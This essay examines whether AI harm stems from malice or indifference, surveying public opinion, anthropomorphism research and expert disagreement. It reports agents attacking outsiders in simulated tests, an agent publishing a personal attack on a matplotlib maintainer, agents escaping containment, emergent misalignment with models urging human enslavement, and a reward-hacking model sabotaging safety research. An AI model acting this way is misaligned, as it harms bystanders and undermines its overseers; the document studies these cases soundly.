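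After reviewing separate incidents involving its Claude models, Anthropic used the terms "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". By recklessness it meant a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. That may be a better word for newcomers than indifference. A reckless driver doesn't hate pedestrians and, if asked, could tell you that speeding past a school is dangerous.

Models differ widely in how often they behave this way. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32 percent, and the other six ranged from zero to 8 percent. When Mythos 5 did not go through with an attack, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, whereas several other models mostly wrote that attacking would be harmful or out of bounds. The low figures for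 newer Claude models are hard to interpret because those models more often suspected they were in an alignment test. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also uncertain, because the model usually wrote that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

Other work by the institute also counts against generalising about "AI". UK AISI analysed cheating on hacking exercises and found that every model sometimes cheated, but that more capable models did not cheat more, which it attributes to differences in training. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would undermine safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed case of sabotage.

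An AI agent sometimes harms a particular person on purpose. Anthropic recounts an incident in which a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used programming library, rejected a code change from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision. This is consistent with the indifference account, which includes harm used as a means to an end, but "it doesn't care about you" will sound odd to someone whom an agent has just singled out for abuse. The indifference account predicts that the attack would have stopped if he had given in, whereas the malice account predicts that it might have continued.

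Explaining the incidents by the system's motives, of either kind, also leaves out the people who set up the test. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who objects to lumping the incidents together. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, while the UK institute had switched on internet access itself. Martin sees a common failure in the cases, which is that nobody was monitoring the agents. A town whose river had run dry would want to know why no one was watching the river, as well as what formula the controller used.

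### Models that voice hostile aims

Indifference is least able to explain emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant supplying code with security holes without mentioning them. When they then asked the model about unrelated topics, about a fifth of its answers to a selected set of questions were misaligned, including statements that AI should enslave humans.

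An Anthropic study found something similar in a more ordinary setting. The company gave a model information about how to cheat on real coding tasks, then trained it on those tasks. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reported that as soon as the model learned to cheat, its results worsened on every test of misalignment. For example, it began sabotaging safety research, though nobody had trained or told it to.

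Both studies included a comparison that makes malice an unlikely explanation, even for a model that recommends enslaving humanity. Betley and colleagues trained another copy on the same insecure code, but changed the examples so that the user asked for it for a computer security class. The effect disappeared. Anthropic found that the wider misbehaviour largely went away when the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, even though the model kept cheating. If the insecure code or the cheating had itself given the model something like hatred of people, changing the stated reason for it should not have mattered so much.

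One explanation is that the model learns what sort of character would act as the examples do, and then answers other questions as that character would. Someone who slips dangerous code to a trusting user is a villain, unlike someone who gives it to a teacher who asked for it. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI later found some support for this explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They identified a pattern of internal activity associated with morally dubious characters, and could increase or reduce the misbehaviour by turning that pattern up or down.

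"Role-play" is therefore a better description than malice, but it shouldn't reassure anyone much. An actor playing a villain doesn't harm anyone, but a model that plays one while it has access to somebody's email may send real messages, which can do harm whether or not the model means them. The comparison with acting also suggests that there is a real self behind the part that knows it is acting, which these experiments do not establish.

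Perhaps neither word is right. Most of the answers from Betley and colleagues' model were not misaligned, whereas people who hate humanity are generally more consistent. The experiments do not address whether anything in such a model resembles the feeling of hatred. They do show that a model can state hostile aims and that developers can cause this unintentionally. In the water controller example, 3a − 2r is a possible formula. Somebody could also train a system towards it on purpose, which would be misuse.

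This makes "AI is never malicious" a bad slogan for teachers. A single screenshot of a chatbot wishing people dead appears to refute it, and a learner who has seen one may reasonably discard the rest of the lesson too. The slogan also implies that hostile language from a model is always meaningless, when it may be a sign that something went wrong in training. "AI does not need malice to do harm" is a more modest claim, and it would stay true even if a thoroughly hostile system appeared.

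### Expert disagreement and the word "misconception"

The hard cases still leave one belief that can be firmly corrected, which is that harm requires hatred. But much of what people say about AI risk concerns the future, and experts disagree about that.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Their answers tended to fall into two clusters. People in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a badly behaved AI, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the other cluster saw advanced AI as an agent that might escape control, and expected it to develop drives for self-preservation.

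Both clusters' views have substantial support. Across the whole sample, 37 percent agreed that future AIs will be tools without their own goals, and 51 percent that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced systems. While 43 percent thought that catastrophic risks are overstated, 77 percent thought that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Some people evidently agreed with both of the last two statements, which are compatible.

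Field also asked how well respondents knew some ideas from AI safety research. Only 21 percent knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (The paper's abstract gives 21 percent as the share who "had heard of" it, which contradicts the paper's table.) People who knew these ideas better tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 percent agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

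Field suggests that scepticism may stem more from unfamiliarity with the research than from real disagreement with it. People who teach the subject have reason to favour this conclusion, but the evidence for it is weak. It rests on correlations, and people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The correlations are also small. The one between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in opinion. About a tenth of the people Field emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers among them came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. Including even a small group chosen for both knowledge and concern can produce a correlation between the two.

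One experiment in the survey bears on whether ignorance drives scepticism. Respondents read a short passage, assigned at random from four, and then rated their agreement with the same statements again. One passage was from Russell's *Of myths and moonshine*, and another was a news article that avoided the subject of catastrophe. Respondents liked Russell's best, but opinions barely moved and Field found no significant difference between the passages. This doesn't support the idea that ignorance drives scepticism, but it doesn't refute it either, because a few minutes' reading is not the same as knowing the literature.

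Field also asked respondents to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, and the published selection of answers shows that experts disagree about what counts as one. One expert named the belief that "AIs can be turned off if they behave badly", which 35 percent of the sample held. Another said that people wrongly dismiss catastrophe as impossible, while a third said that people wrongly think AI will eventually destroy humans. Others objected to the idea that current methods lead to general AI, or to the focus on rogue systems instead of slow damage to society. Some of these answers conflict, so a teacher could not correct everything on the list without contradicting herself. One answer describes the malice account, the belief that AI will become conscious "and try to eliminate humans like many movies". It is one of the few answers that experts in both clusters could probably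 accept.

In a much larger survey by the research group AI Impacts, which Field cites, roughly 40 percent of respondents put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10 percent. Both surveys predate the incidents and rapid progress of 2026, so opinion may well have shifted.

Some of the disagreement comes from people who know the arguments well. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to change society over decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly, and they think people can keep control of it. They regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative. They argue that a system will have to prove itself on less important decisions before anyone trusts it with important ones, and that a system that followed instructions with no common sense would fail at that earlier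 stage.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not dispute that a system can pursue a badly chosen objective, but they do dispute that it follows that the system will have enough power to do enormous damage. The break-in at Hugging Face counts against part of their argument, because the agents took access that nobody had given them. On the other hand, Martin blamed a lack of monitoring, an ordinary engineering failure with an ordinary remedy, and Hugging Face eventually locked the agents out.

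The table sorts the main claims by how firmly the evidence settles them. Only those in the "False" column are misconceptions that a lesson should try to correct. For a contested forecast, a teacher can at most explain why experts disagree.

| Subject | False | Well supported | Contested forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | AI could harm people only if it came to hate them. | AI agents have attacked outsiders in pursuit of a task, and investigators have found no sign that they wanted to hurt anyone. | Misaligned AI will cause a catastrophe. |
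| Hostile aims | AI models never express hostile aims. | Narrow training can make a model voice hostile aims in unrelated conversations. | Future systems will hold such aims steadily enough to act on them. |
| Knowledge of harm | A model that can say an act is harmful will not do it. | In simulated tests, several models attacked where, asked separately, they said it would harm a real person. | Better training will close this gap before models gain much more power. |
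| Shutdown | A machine would need a fear of death to resist being switched off. | Many different goals can give a system a reason to avoid shutdown, under certain conditions. | People will always be able to switch off an advanced AI. |
| Expert opinion | Experts agree about how dangerous AI is. | Experts disagree widely, and many think researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. | AI will remain a tool under human control. |

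## What people believe about why AI would do harm

Pollsters have often asked people how much they worry about AI, but seldom how they think it would cause harm. No known survey asks directly whether AI would harm people out of hatred, out of indifference, by mistake or on somebody's orders, so the share of the public that expects malice from AI is unknown. Indirect evidence from interviews, open-ended survey answers and metaphors suggests that fairly few people bring up a hostile machine unprompted, and that more people blame humans with bad intentions.

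### Measuring worry

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 percent of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. A majority saw a risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). In a third poll, covered in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), eight in ten wanted AI kept under human control. These results don't show why people think AI would do harm, since someone who fears a vengeful machine and someone who fears a badly specified one could give the same answers in all three polls.

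Quinnipiac's poll came a little closer to the question of why AI would do harm because it also covered misuse. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said that Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to hurt others than about a future AI threatening humans. That doesn't explain why they think a future AI would threaten anyone.

Questions about losing control have the same limitation. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) told respondents to consider only the AI system's behaviour, not the intentions of its developers or operators. One statement was that future systems may develop in harmful ways that people cannot control. This wording rules out misuse, but people can agree with it whatever motive they imagine the system having, or even if they imagine it has none.

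*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) surveyed 1,078 people in the UK about eight hopes and fears for AI. The survey described one fear, which the researchers called "uprising", as "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us". Forty-four percent had heard of it, 45 percent were concerned about it and 30 percent thought it likely. Computers could become more powerful than us without rebelling, so despite the label, these figures don't show how many people feared a rebellion. When people were asked how they would describe AI to a friend, a quarter of the 622 who answered mentioned robots. Only 14 mentioned a work of fiction, and two of those named *The Terminator*.

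*Study Report*, by Travis M., describes a more detailed American study by the website Clearer Thinking. The study came close to testing an explanation but measured only worry. In October 2025, 403 people rated their concern about 16 possible problems on a scale from 0 to 4. Misinformation worried them most, followed by scams and authoritarian control, all of which involve people using AI against other people. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at everything, ranked 13th, although the differences between neighbouring ranks were often too small to be reliable.

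About half the participants read a one-sentence definition of each problem, and the other half also read a longer description. The longer description of superintelligence is a short version of the indifference account, in which an inventor tells a system to make as much money as possible and it takes over the planet's resources and lets nobody stop it. The 203 people who read it saw how AI could do enormous harm without hatred, but nobody then asked them why AI might be dangerous. Across all 16 problems, the longer descriptions raised average concern by 0.14 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, but a participant could have switched from the malice account to the indifference account without changing any ratings.

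The study also found no link between how much people said they knew about AI and how concerned they were (rank correlation −0.06). This differs from Field's survey of experts, in which those who knew particular ideas from safety research tended to be more worried. But someone can know a lot about using chatbots and nothing about safety ideas such as instrumental convergence. The range of self-ratings was also narrow, with one person claiming no knowledge and ten calling themselves experts. Travis M. reasonably concludes that ignorance is not the main source of people's concern, but the finding doesn't show whether concerned people have an accurate idea of what could go wrong.

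### Reasons in people's own words

Open-ended questions are more informative because respondents have to name the cause themselves. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) surveyed 5,023 American adults in June 2025. Fifty-seven percent rated the risks of AI to society as high, and Pew asked them for their main reason. According to a summary by New Space Economy (2025), 27 percent of this group mentioned AI weakening human abilities and connections, 17 percent mentioned a loss of human control, and 11 percent mentioned malicious uses such as scams and hacking.

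Roughly one adult in ten named loss of control. Some may have been thinking of a machine that turns on its makers. Others may have meant that people will hand over too many decisions, which would not require the machine to have a motive.

The most detailed figures come from *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) by Civiqs, an American polling firm. Between April and August 2025, Civiqs asked people in what ways they thought AI was unsafe. AI sorted 4,565 typed answers into 11 groups, and staff reviewed the results. Civiqs placed each answer under the concern the person expressed most strongly, and left out answers from people who did not think AI was unsafe or seemed confused.

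Mistakes and false information came first with 21 percent, followed by malicious use by bad actors with 14 percent and a lack of control and regulation with 12 percent. Civiqs put 8 percent in a group it called "AI Becoming Autonomous/Terminator Scenario". Another 8 percent were mainly worried about deepfakes and impersonation, which, like malicious use, are things people do with AI. Together, those two groups make up 22 percent, nearly three times the share for the Terminator group.

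Not everyone, even in the 8 percent, thought AI would act out of malice. Many mentioned *The Terminator* or Skynet, the military AI that attacks humanity in those films. But one respondent expected that AI might "work outside the parameters of its makers", which is a fair description of misalignment. Another thought it would make people serve it or "get rid of us", but gave no reason. Civiqs describes the most extreme fear in this group as an AI deciding that humans are "inferior or unnecessary". Deciding that people are inferior would suggest contempt, which is a form of malice, but deciding that they are unnecessary is closer to indifference. None of the three answers Civiqs printed for this group mentions hatred.

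Probably fewer than 8 percent of people therefore volunteered the malice account as their main reason, but a much larger share could believe it. Whitmarsh pointed out that people recognise many more causes of climate change than they mention unprompted. Civiqs also asked about safety in general and counted each person once, so an illustrator who had lost work to an image generator would probably be counted under jobs even if she also believed in Skynet. If Civiqs had asked how AI could wipe out humanity, many more people might have described the plot of The Terminator because they knew no other story about it.

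### Bad actors and glitches

The FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit that studies how people think about social issues, interviewed 25 Americans over Zoom in October 2020 to look for assumptions that people rarely state. Its researchers chose people who differed in age, race, income and politics, and spoke with each for about two hours. The institute describes the method in *Communicating about the Social Implications of AI* and acknowledges that the sample was too small to be statistically representative. The researchers generally reported a way of thinking only if it appeared in a large majority of the interviews.

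*Communicating About the Social Implications of AI* (Conklin, L'Hôte et al., 2021) found that when participants thought of AI, they thought of devices such as Alexa and Fitbit more readily than robots taking over. They regarded technology as objective and its makers as well-meaning, so they tended to blame harm from AI on a person who had set out to misuse it. Otherwise they blamed "glitches and inaccuracies", which they saw as exceptions in a technology they considered generally more accurate than people. These findings give little support to the idea that the public sees AI as an enemy.

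People who blame bad actors for AI harm still see bad intent as the cause, but they place it in the user rather than the machine. They are partly right, because criminals do use AI. But like people who think the machine itself is malicious, they wrongly assume that AI does serious harm only when someone or something intends it. If a teacher tells them that AI doesn't hate them, they will agree, since they never thought it did, and they may even take this as confirmation that AI is safe in the hands of decent people. The water controller would be a better example for them, because the river ran dry even though the controller's designers meant well.

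People who blame glitches agree with the indifference account that harm can occur without ill will. But a glitch is a malfunction, and the natural remedy is a better machine. That remedy would not have saved the river, because the water controller was working properly. Someone who thinks all AI harm comes from glitches will probably expect more capable systems to be safer. This is an inference from the interviews, and none of the studies tested it.

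When participants did talk about robots taking over, they reasoned mostly about power. They assumed that AI would keep improving, and concluded that it would eventually surpass people and might replace them. Conklin and colleagues see the same assumption behind the more extreme science-fiction scenarios. A person could believe all this without thinking that AI would be hostile to people.

These interviews predate ChatGPT, but a later study by the same organisation, FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), found some of the same thinking. It calls one common set of assumptions "Bad actors, not rigged systems" and another "AI versus humans". The second describes something closer to rivalry than to malice. People who think this way worry that AI will take jobs and make everyone lazier and less able to keep up relationships. They also overlook the people who design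 and run AI, and so imagine it as more independent than it is. Some participants did believe that AI thinks for itself and could one day take over.

According to the report, everyone holds several such sets of assumptions, some of which compete. A person might blame hackers when talking about fraud and the machine when talking about the future, roughly as diSessa's "knowledge in pieces" account would predict.

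Both studies mainly concerned bias and injustice in present-day uses of AI. In 2020, the interviewers steered the later part of each conversation towards two of three subjects: policing, child welfare and health care. People discussing these subjects would naturally think of dishonest users and faulty records, and would have little reason to imagine a superintelligence. The institute also wants to build support for regulation, and it says the definitions it tested help to correct several ideas, including the belief that AI poses an existential threat. Experts disagree about that threat, so if fewer people believed in it, that would not show that they understood AI better.

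### Metaphors for AI

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked about a thousand Americans a month to complete the sentence "AI is like..." and give a reason. They recruited 12,933 people online between May 2023 and August 2024, with some gaps, and matched the sample to the US population on gender, ethnicity, education and age. They removed answers that looked as if ChatGPT had written them, which left 11,790 metaphors. They used a program to group these by meaning, then merged the groups by hand into 20.

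The most common metaphors for AI were a tool and a brain (10 percent each), followed by a search engine (9 percent) and an assistant and a robot (8 percent each). Genies made up 4 percent. None of the 20 groups was for enemies. The closest were thieves (0.5 percent, or 57 people) and characters from folklore (1 percent), who ranged from fairy godmothers to the devil. The robot group included a reference to the Terminator, but also a comparison of AI to a robot that "processes information but has no feelings".

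Cheng and colleagues also scored each metaphor automatically for how human, warm and competent it made AI seem. They measured humanness by using a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". Over the period, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34 percent and average warmth by 41 percent, while competence fell by 8 percent. All 20 groups except thieves had a positive average for warmth.

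The warmth scores are rather crude, since they measure how close a metaphor's wording is to lists of warm and cold words. The method rated "It grinds my gears" and "Shoddy thief" as warm, and rated a comparison to a "forever friend" who can't get up and leave as cold. Such errors matter less in an average over thousands of answers, but they are a reason to be cautious about the scores for small groups.

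A more serious limitation is that the researchers asked for the best metaphor for how AI works, not for how it might do harm. People who see today's chatbot as a helpful assistant can still picture a future AI as murderous. The study does suggest that most people don't think of AI in general as an enemy, and that more of them were coming to see it as someone rather than something. If so, they may naturally assume that it has some attitude towards people, and they can imagine a friend turning against them more easily than they can imagine a tool doing so.

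### The same assumption among people who aren't worried

The belief that harm requires hatred can also make people feel safe. They may reason that machines have no feelings, so AI cannot come to hate us and therefore will not hurt us. An analysis of objections to a 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, gives a rough idea of how often people reason this way. In the statement, the Center called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

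In a first survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, 59 percent of Americans agreed with the CAIS statement on AI and 26 percent disagreed. Its follow-up, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, surveyed a new sample and sorted the reasons given by the 342 people who disagreed. The most common reason was that other problems mattered more. The second, given by 23.4 percent, was a flat denial that AI would cause extinction. Others said that AI would remain under human control (8.8 percent), or that it couldn't do such harm because it was not sentient, sophisticated or autonomous enough (5 percent).

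The argument from lack of feelings could appear only in the last group, which was 5 percent of 342 people, or about 17. Few critics of the statement therefore gave this reason, though others may have taken it for granted. The researchers also warn that stated reasons can be rationalisations. Rethink Priorities did not formally sort the answers of people who agreed with the statement, though those answers might have shown how people who fear extinction imagine it happening.

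### Misconceptions among students and teachers

Education researchers have studied what students, teachers and other non-specialists get wrong about AI, but they have focused mostly on misconceptions about how it works. *(Mis)conceptions about Artificial Intelligence* (Bahr, 2026), a short overview for teachers, lists some of the most persistent errors that Bahr and his colleagues have documented. People believe that more data is always better, that AI can generalise as humans do, that its decisions are objective and that its programmers know exactly how it reaches its conclusions. The list includes no beliefs about why an AI system would harm anyone.

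The belief that programmers understand everything an AI system does could still support the malice account, or the habit of blaming bad actors. If programmers did understand everything, the system could hardly pursue a goal that nobody intended, so any harm would have to come from a programmer who wanted it or a machine that had somehow acquired a will of its own. This connection is plausible, but researchers would have to ask the same people about both beliefs to find out whether those who hold one tend to hold the other.

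Bahr reports that some of these ideas persist after teaching, and that in science education the same person may hold contradictory ideas in different contexts. Both observations fit the research on physics and biology. He also notes that researchers know less about the structure of people's ideas about AI than about that of their ideas in science.

Some of his corrections are also wrong. He tells teachers that current chatbots are "just stochastic parrots with good marketing", meaning that they only repeat patterns in their training data, and that every AI in use is specialised for a narrow task. That is a poor description of agents that worked out how to break into a company nobody had told them to attack. A student who learned it would have good reason to dismiss the indifference account, because a system that only repeats patterns has no objective to pursue. Teachers who use lists of misconceptions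 about AI should check that the answers given as correct are still accurate.

### A direct question

One recent survey asked about the cause of an AI catastrophe, but the respondents were AI models. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and which of four options was the most likely main cause. On average, 88 percent of a model's answers blamed "rogue AI" and 10 percent blamed competition between developers or countries. Organisational failures accounted for 1 percent, and malicious use for almost none.

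Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, including published expert surveys, so their answers can't be used as a substitute for the public's. The models' answers look very different from those Americans gave Civiqs and Quinnipiac, in which bad actors featured prominently. But those polls were not specifically about what might cause extinction, and someone who worries mainly about scammers today might still choose rogue AI as the most likely cause of a catastrophe.

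Surveying people with Kauk's question would be inexpensive, but the question would need some changes to measure belief in the malice account. His definition of "rogue AI" covers flawed objectives, power-seeking and deception, and there is no separate option for a machine that hates people. Respondents thinking of Skynet and respondents thinking of the water controller would choose the same answer. A better survey would split that option in two. It would also ask people to explain in their own words how the catastrophe would happen before showing them a list of options, which could suggest an answer. It should let them choose more than one cause, since a person can reasonably expect harm from both criminals and badly chosen objectives.

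## Anthropomorphism and the language used for AI

Anthropomorphism means attributing human mental states or traits to something nonhuman. The malice account depends on it, since anyone who believes that a machine hates people must also believe that it can hate. Some researchers think writers encourage anthropomorphism by saying that AI systems "think", "decide" and "want", and would prefer plainer technical words. If such words do affect what readers believe, replacing them would be an easy way to correct the malice account.

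### A triangle that bullies

In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed undergraduate women a film, about two and a half minutes long, in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. The shapes are faceless cardboard cut-outs. The researchers asked 34 of the women simply to write down what happened. Only one described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she called the large triangle "he" near the end. The rest described the shapes as living things, nearly always people. In a typical description, two men fight over a woman.

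Heider and Simmel told another 36 women to treat the shapes as people and asked what kind of person each one was. Of these women, 35 described the large triangle with words such as "aggressive", "mean" or "bully". A couple of the women thought the other two shapes had started the fight by teasing it, but even then the large triangle generally came across as a bully. Heider and Simmel thought this was because it keeps hitting the small triangle until its opponent is pinned against a wall.

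The women who watched Heider and Simmel's film were partly picking up a story the animator had put there. *Our storytelling nature* (Gottschall, 2021) reports that Heider wrote in his autobiography that he had planned the large triangle as "a bully who intruded" on a pair of lovers or friends. But Heider and Simmel also showed the film backwards, a version with no planned story, to 44 women. All but two still saw human actions, though their stories varied much more. In one, the large triangle is a prisoner who escapes his executioner. So people hardly needed the animator's help to see characters, but they needed it to agree on a villain. Similarly, people may see a person in a chatbot almost automatically, but whether they see an enemy probably depends more on what it does and what stories they know.

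### When people anthropomorphise

*On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) proposes three factors that make people more likely to treat an object as a person. The first is how readily knowledge about humans comes to mind and seems to fit. People know a great deal about themselves, and they draw on that knowledge when something resembles a person. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, which applies the theory to robots, lists voice and gestures among the features that prompt people to do this. The second factor is the wish to understand and predict what the object will do, called effectance motivation. The third is the wish for company, so the theory predicts that people who feel disconnected from others will anthropomorphise more.

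The theory is older than today's chatbots but seems to fit them well. Chatbots converse fluently, their developers can't fully predict them, and some people use them for company. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, use the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the impression of a mind that fluent text creates, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. They think people may respond this way even when they know they are talking to a computer.

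The second factor is probably the most relevant to the malice account. *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic* describes an experiment in which people anthropomorphised gadgets more when they read that the gadgets worked unpredictably. If the same is true of AI, a system will seem most like a person when it does something unexpected, which is also when people want to know why it did harm. Anthropomorphising a thing also makes it seem more predictable, according to the same paper, so seeing an AI as malicious gives people some idea of what to expect from it. A teacher who corrects the malice account without offering another way to predict the system's behaviour may find that learners soon return to it.

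### Goals, feelings, consciousness and ill will

"The AI wants something" can mean several things. It may mean that the system has a goal, in the sense that its behaviour tends towards some result and adjusts when circumstances change. It may mean that the system has feelings, such as anger or pleasure, or that it is conscious and has experiences. Or it may mean that the system is malicious and wants someone to suffer.

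A machine or an animal can have some of these without the others. The water controller with a score of 3a has a goal in this thin sense, but there is no reason to think it feels anything. A cow has feelings and pursues things it needs, but presumably bears the farmer no ill will. Psychologists make a related distinction between agency, which includes planning and self-control, and experience, which includes pain and pleasure. As Freire and colleagues point out, crediting a system with agency does not require crediting it with experience. Ill will, as most people imagine it, involves both, since it combines a plan to hurt someone with hatred of them. The formula 3a − 2r would produce the hostile behaviour without the hatred.

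In practice, people who attribute one mental quality to an AI tend to attribute others to it. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) studied autonomy (governing oneself) and sentience (sensing and feeling). In a pilot study, Americans associated sentience with emotions, pain and pleasure, but also with free will and human-like intelligence.

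The main study consisted of four experiments with 2,702 American adults, who read about an imaginary assistant called Corion. In the first experiment, half the participants read that Corion could turn itself on and choose its own goals, and the other half read that it could do neither. In the autonomous version, Corion switched itself on when a cool breeze came in and gave up its calculations to read about wind. The description didn't say that Corion felt anything, but participants who read it rated Corion's sentience about 30 points higher on a 100-point scale. The second experiment described Corion as either able or unable to feel. The sentient Corion enjoyed the breeze, and participants rated it about 37 points higher on autonomy, which the description hadn't mentioned. Both effects are large, at 1.30 and 1.64 standard deviations.

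In the last two experiments, participants learned about both capacities, and these effects were much smaller. Sentience accounted for 4 or 5 percent of the variation in perceived autonomy that other factors left unexplained, and autonomy for about 2 percent of the variation in perceived sentience. People seem to fill gaps in a description with whatever usually goes with what they have been told. A teacher who explains that a system pursues goals should therefore probably add immediately that this is not evidence either way about whether it has feelings.

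Pauketat and colleagues also asked participants whether robots and AI might harm people. Describing Corion as autonomous slightly raised perceived harm in all three experiments that varied autonomy. In the first, the difference was about half a point on a seven-point scale, or 0.28 standard deviations. In the largest experiment, with 1,451 people, autonomy accounted for 0.3 percent of the variation in perceived harm. Describing Corion as sentient raised perceived harm by 0.32 standard deviations in the second experiment and made no reliable difference in the third or fourth.

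Pauketat and colleagues suggest that the second result arose because readers assumed a machine with feelings would also act independently. Another possible explanation is that readers expected Corion to hold a grudge, since they had also read that its boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime. The later experiments support the first explanation, because Corion's feelings no longer made a difference once the description said whether it was autonomous.

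If people feared AI mainly because it might come to hate them, a machine that can feel should worry them more than one that can't. The results show little sign of this, but they are weak evidence against that explanation. The researchers asked about AI in general, not Corion, and didn't ask why AI would do harm. The sentient Corion was also fairly cheerful. Pauketat and colleagues report that sentience had a larger average effect than autonomy (0.90 standard deviations against 0.70), but that average covers all the reactions they measured, including how much of a mind Corion seemed to have, so we can't infer much about fear from it.

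### When "it wants to win" is a good description

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a way to decide when talk of goals is justified. As Freire and colleagues summarise his view, people can best predict and explain some systems by treating them as if they had beliefs, desires and goals, an approach Dennett called the intentional stance. He contrasted it with predicting a system's behaviour from the laws of physics or from what its designer built it to do.

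A chess program is the usual example. Nobody watching a game could predict the program's next move from the electrical currents in the machine, and few people could predict it from the code. But anyone who plays chess can assume that the program wants to win, see that its opponent has left a queen undefended, and predict that the program will take it. On Dennett's view, the success of such predictions justifies describing the program this way. The person making them doesn't need to settle whether the program feels anything.

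The statement "the model wants to win" can be a good prediction if the system keeps finding ways to win in situations that nobody prepared it for. It can be shorthand if the speaker could replace "wants" with an account of how the system selects its moves. It is an error if it leads someone to expect other things that usually accompany wanting to win, such as being upset by a defeat or disliking the opponent. An engineer may mean the statement as harmless shorthand while a listener takes it in this mistaken sense.

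The same standard applies to ill will. For a controller with a score of 3a, "it wants cooling water" and "it hates the river" both predict a dry riverbed. But hatred also predicts that the controller will keep spare water from the river, which that score gives it no reason to do. Assuming hatred therefore adds only a wrong prediction to what the goal already predicts. A teacher can use this test without banning words for mental states. Learners who think an AI system hates people can predict what it will do when harming someone gains it nothing, then check what it did.

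A successful prediction from the intentional stance doesn't show what is going on inside a system, and Freire and colleagues distinguish "as-if" descriptions of goals from claims about real understanding or consciousness. The stance also works badly for systems that behave inconsistently. For example, anyone who assumed that Betley and colleagues' model had the goal of enslaving humanity would have predicted most of its answers wrongly.

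### The case against human words

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, by Betty Li Hou, Sophie Hao, Sunoo Park and Tal Linzen, collects the critics' arguments before testing their main assumption. It cites *De-anthropomorphizing "AI"* by Inie, Zukerman and Bender (2026), whose subtitle calls for a move from "wishful mnemonics" to accurate nomenclature. A wishful mnemonic names a piece of software after what its programmers hope it does, such as calling a routine "understand".

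Critics object that describing AI in human terms implies things nobody has established. "Hallucination", the common term for a chatbot's invented facts, may suggest that the system perceives things. Such words could lead people to overestimate a system and trust it with decisions it makes badly, such as identifying suspects for the police. The problem affects experts too, as Freire and colleagues note, because a researcher who writes that a model "understands" has assumed the answer to a question still in dispute. Grammar may also contribute, since "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" has the same form as a sentence about a person speaking.

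Describing AI in human terms can also hide the people behind it. "Recommender systems influence what you buy" leaves out the companies that run those systems. Hou and colleagues rewrote sentences like this for their experiment to include the companies. The change makes the sentences more accurate, which is particularly useful because the FrameWorks Institute found that people tend to overlook those who design and run AI. That accuracy would be a good reason to choose words carefully even if readers' opinions never changed.

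### Testing the words

Hou and colleagues recruited Americans online between January and May 2026, excluding anyone with a computer science background. After they removed people who did poorly on a reading test, 815 remained. Of these, 718 read seven or eight pages of articles about either recommendation systems or large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The articles came in two versions. One said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the other used the phrase "the mechanisms behind them" instead. The second version generally replaced verbs associated with people, or presented AI as a tool somebody was using.

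Participants answered questions before and after reading, which gave the researchers 13 measures of opinion. These covered who is responsible when AI does harm, whether people might lose control of it, whether it will replace human workers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society.

A non-significant test result doesn't show that there is no effect, so Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A factor of 7 in favour of no effect means the results would be seven times as probable if the wording made no difference as they would be if it made a plausibly sized difference. By convention, a factor above 3 is moderate evidence and one above 10 is strong.

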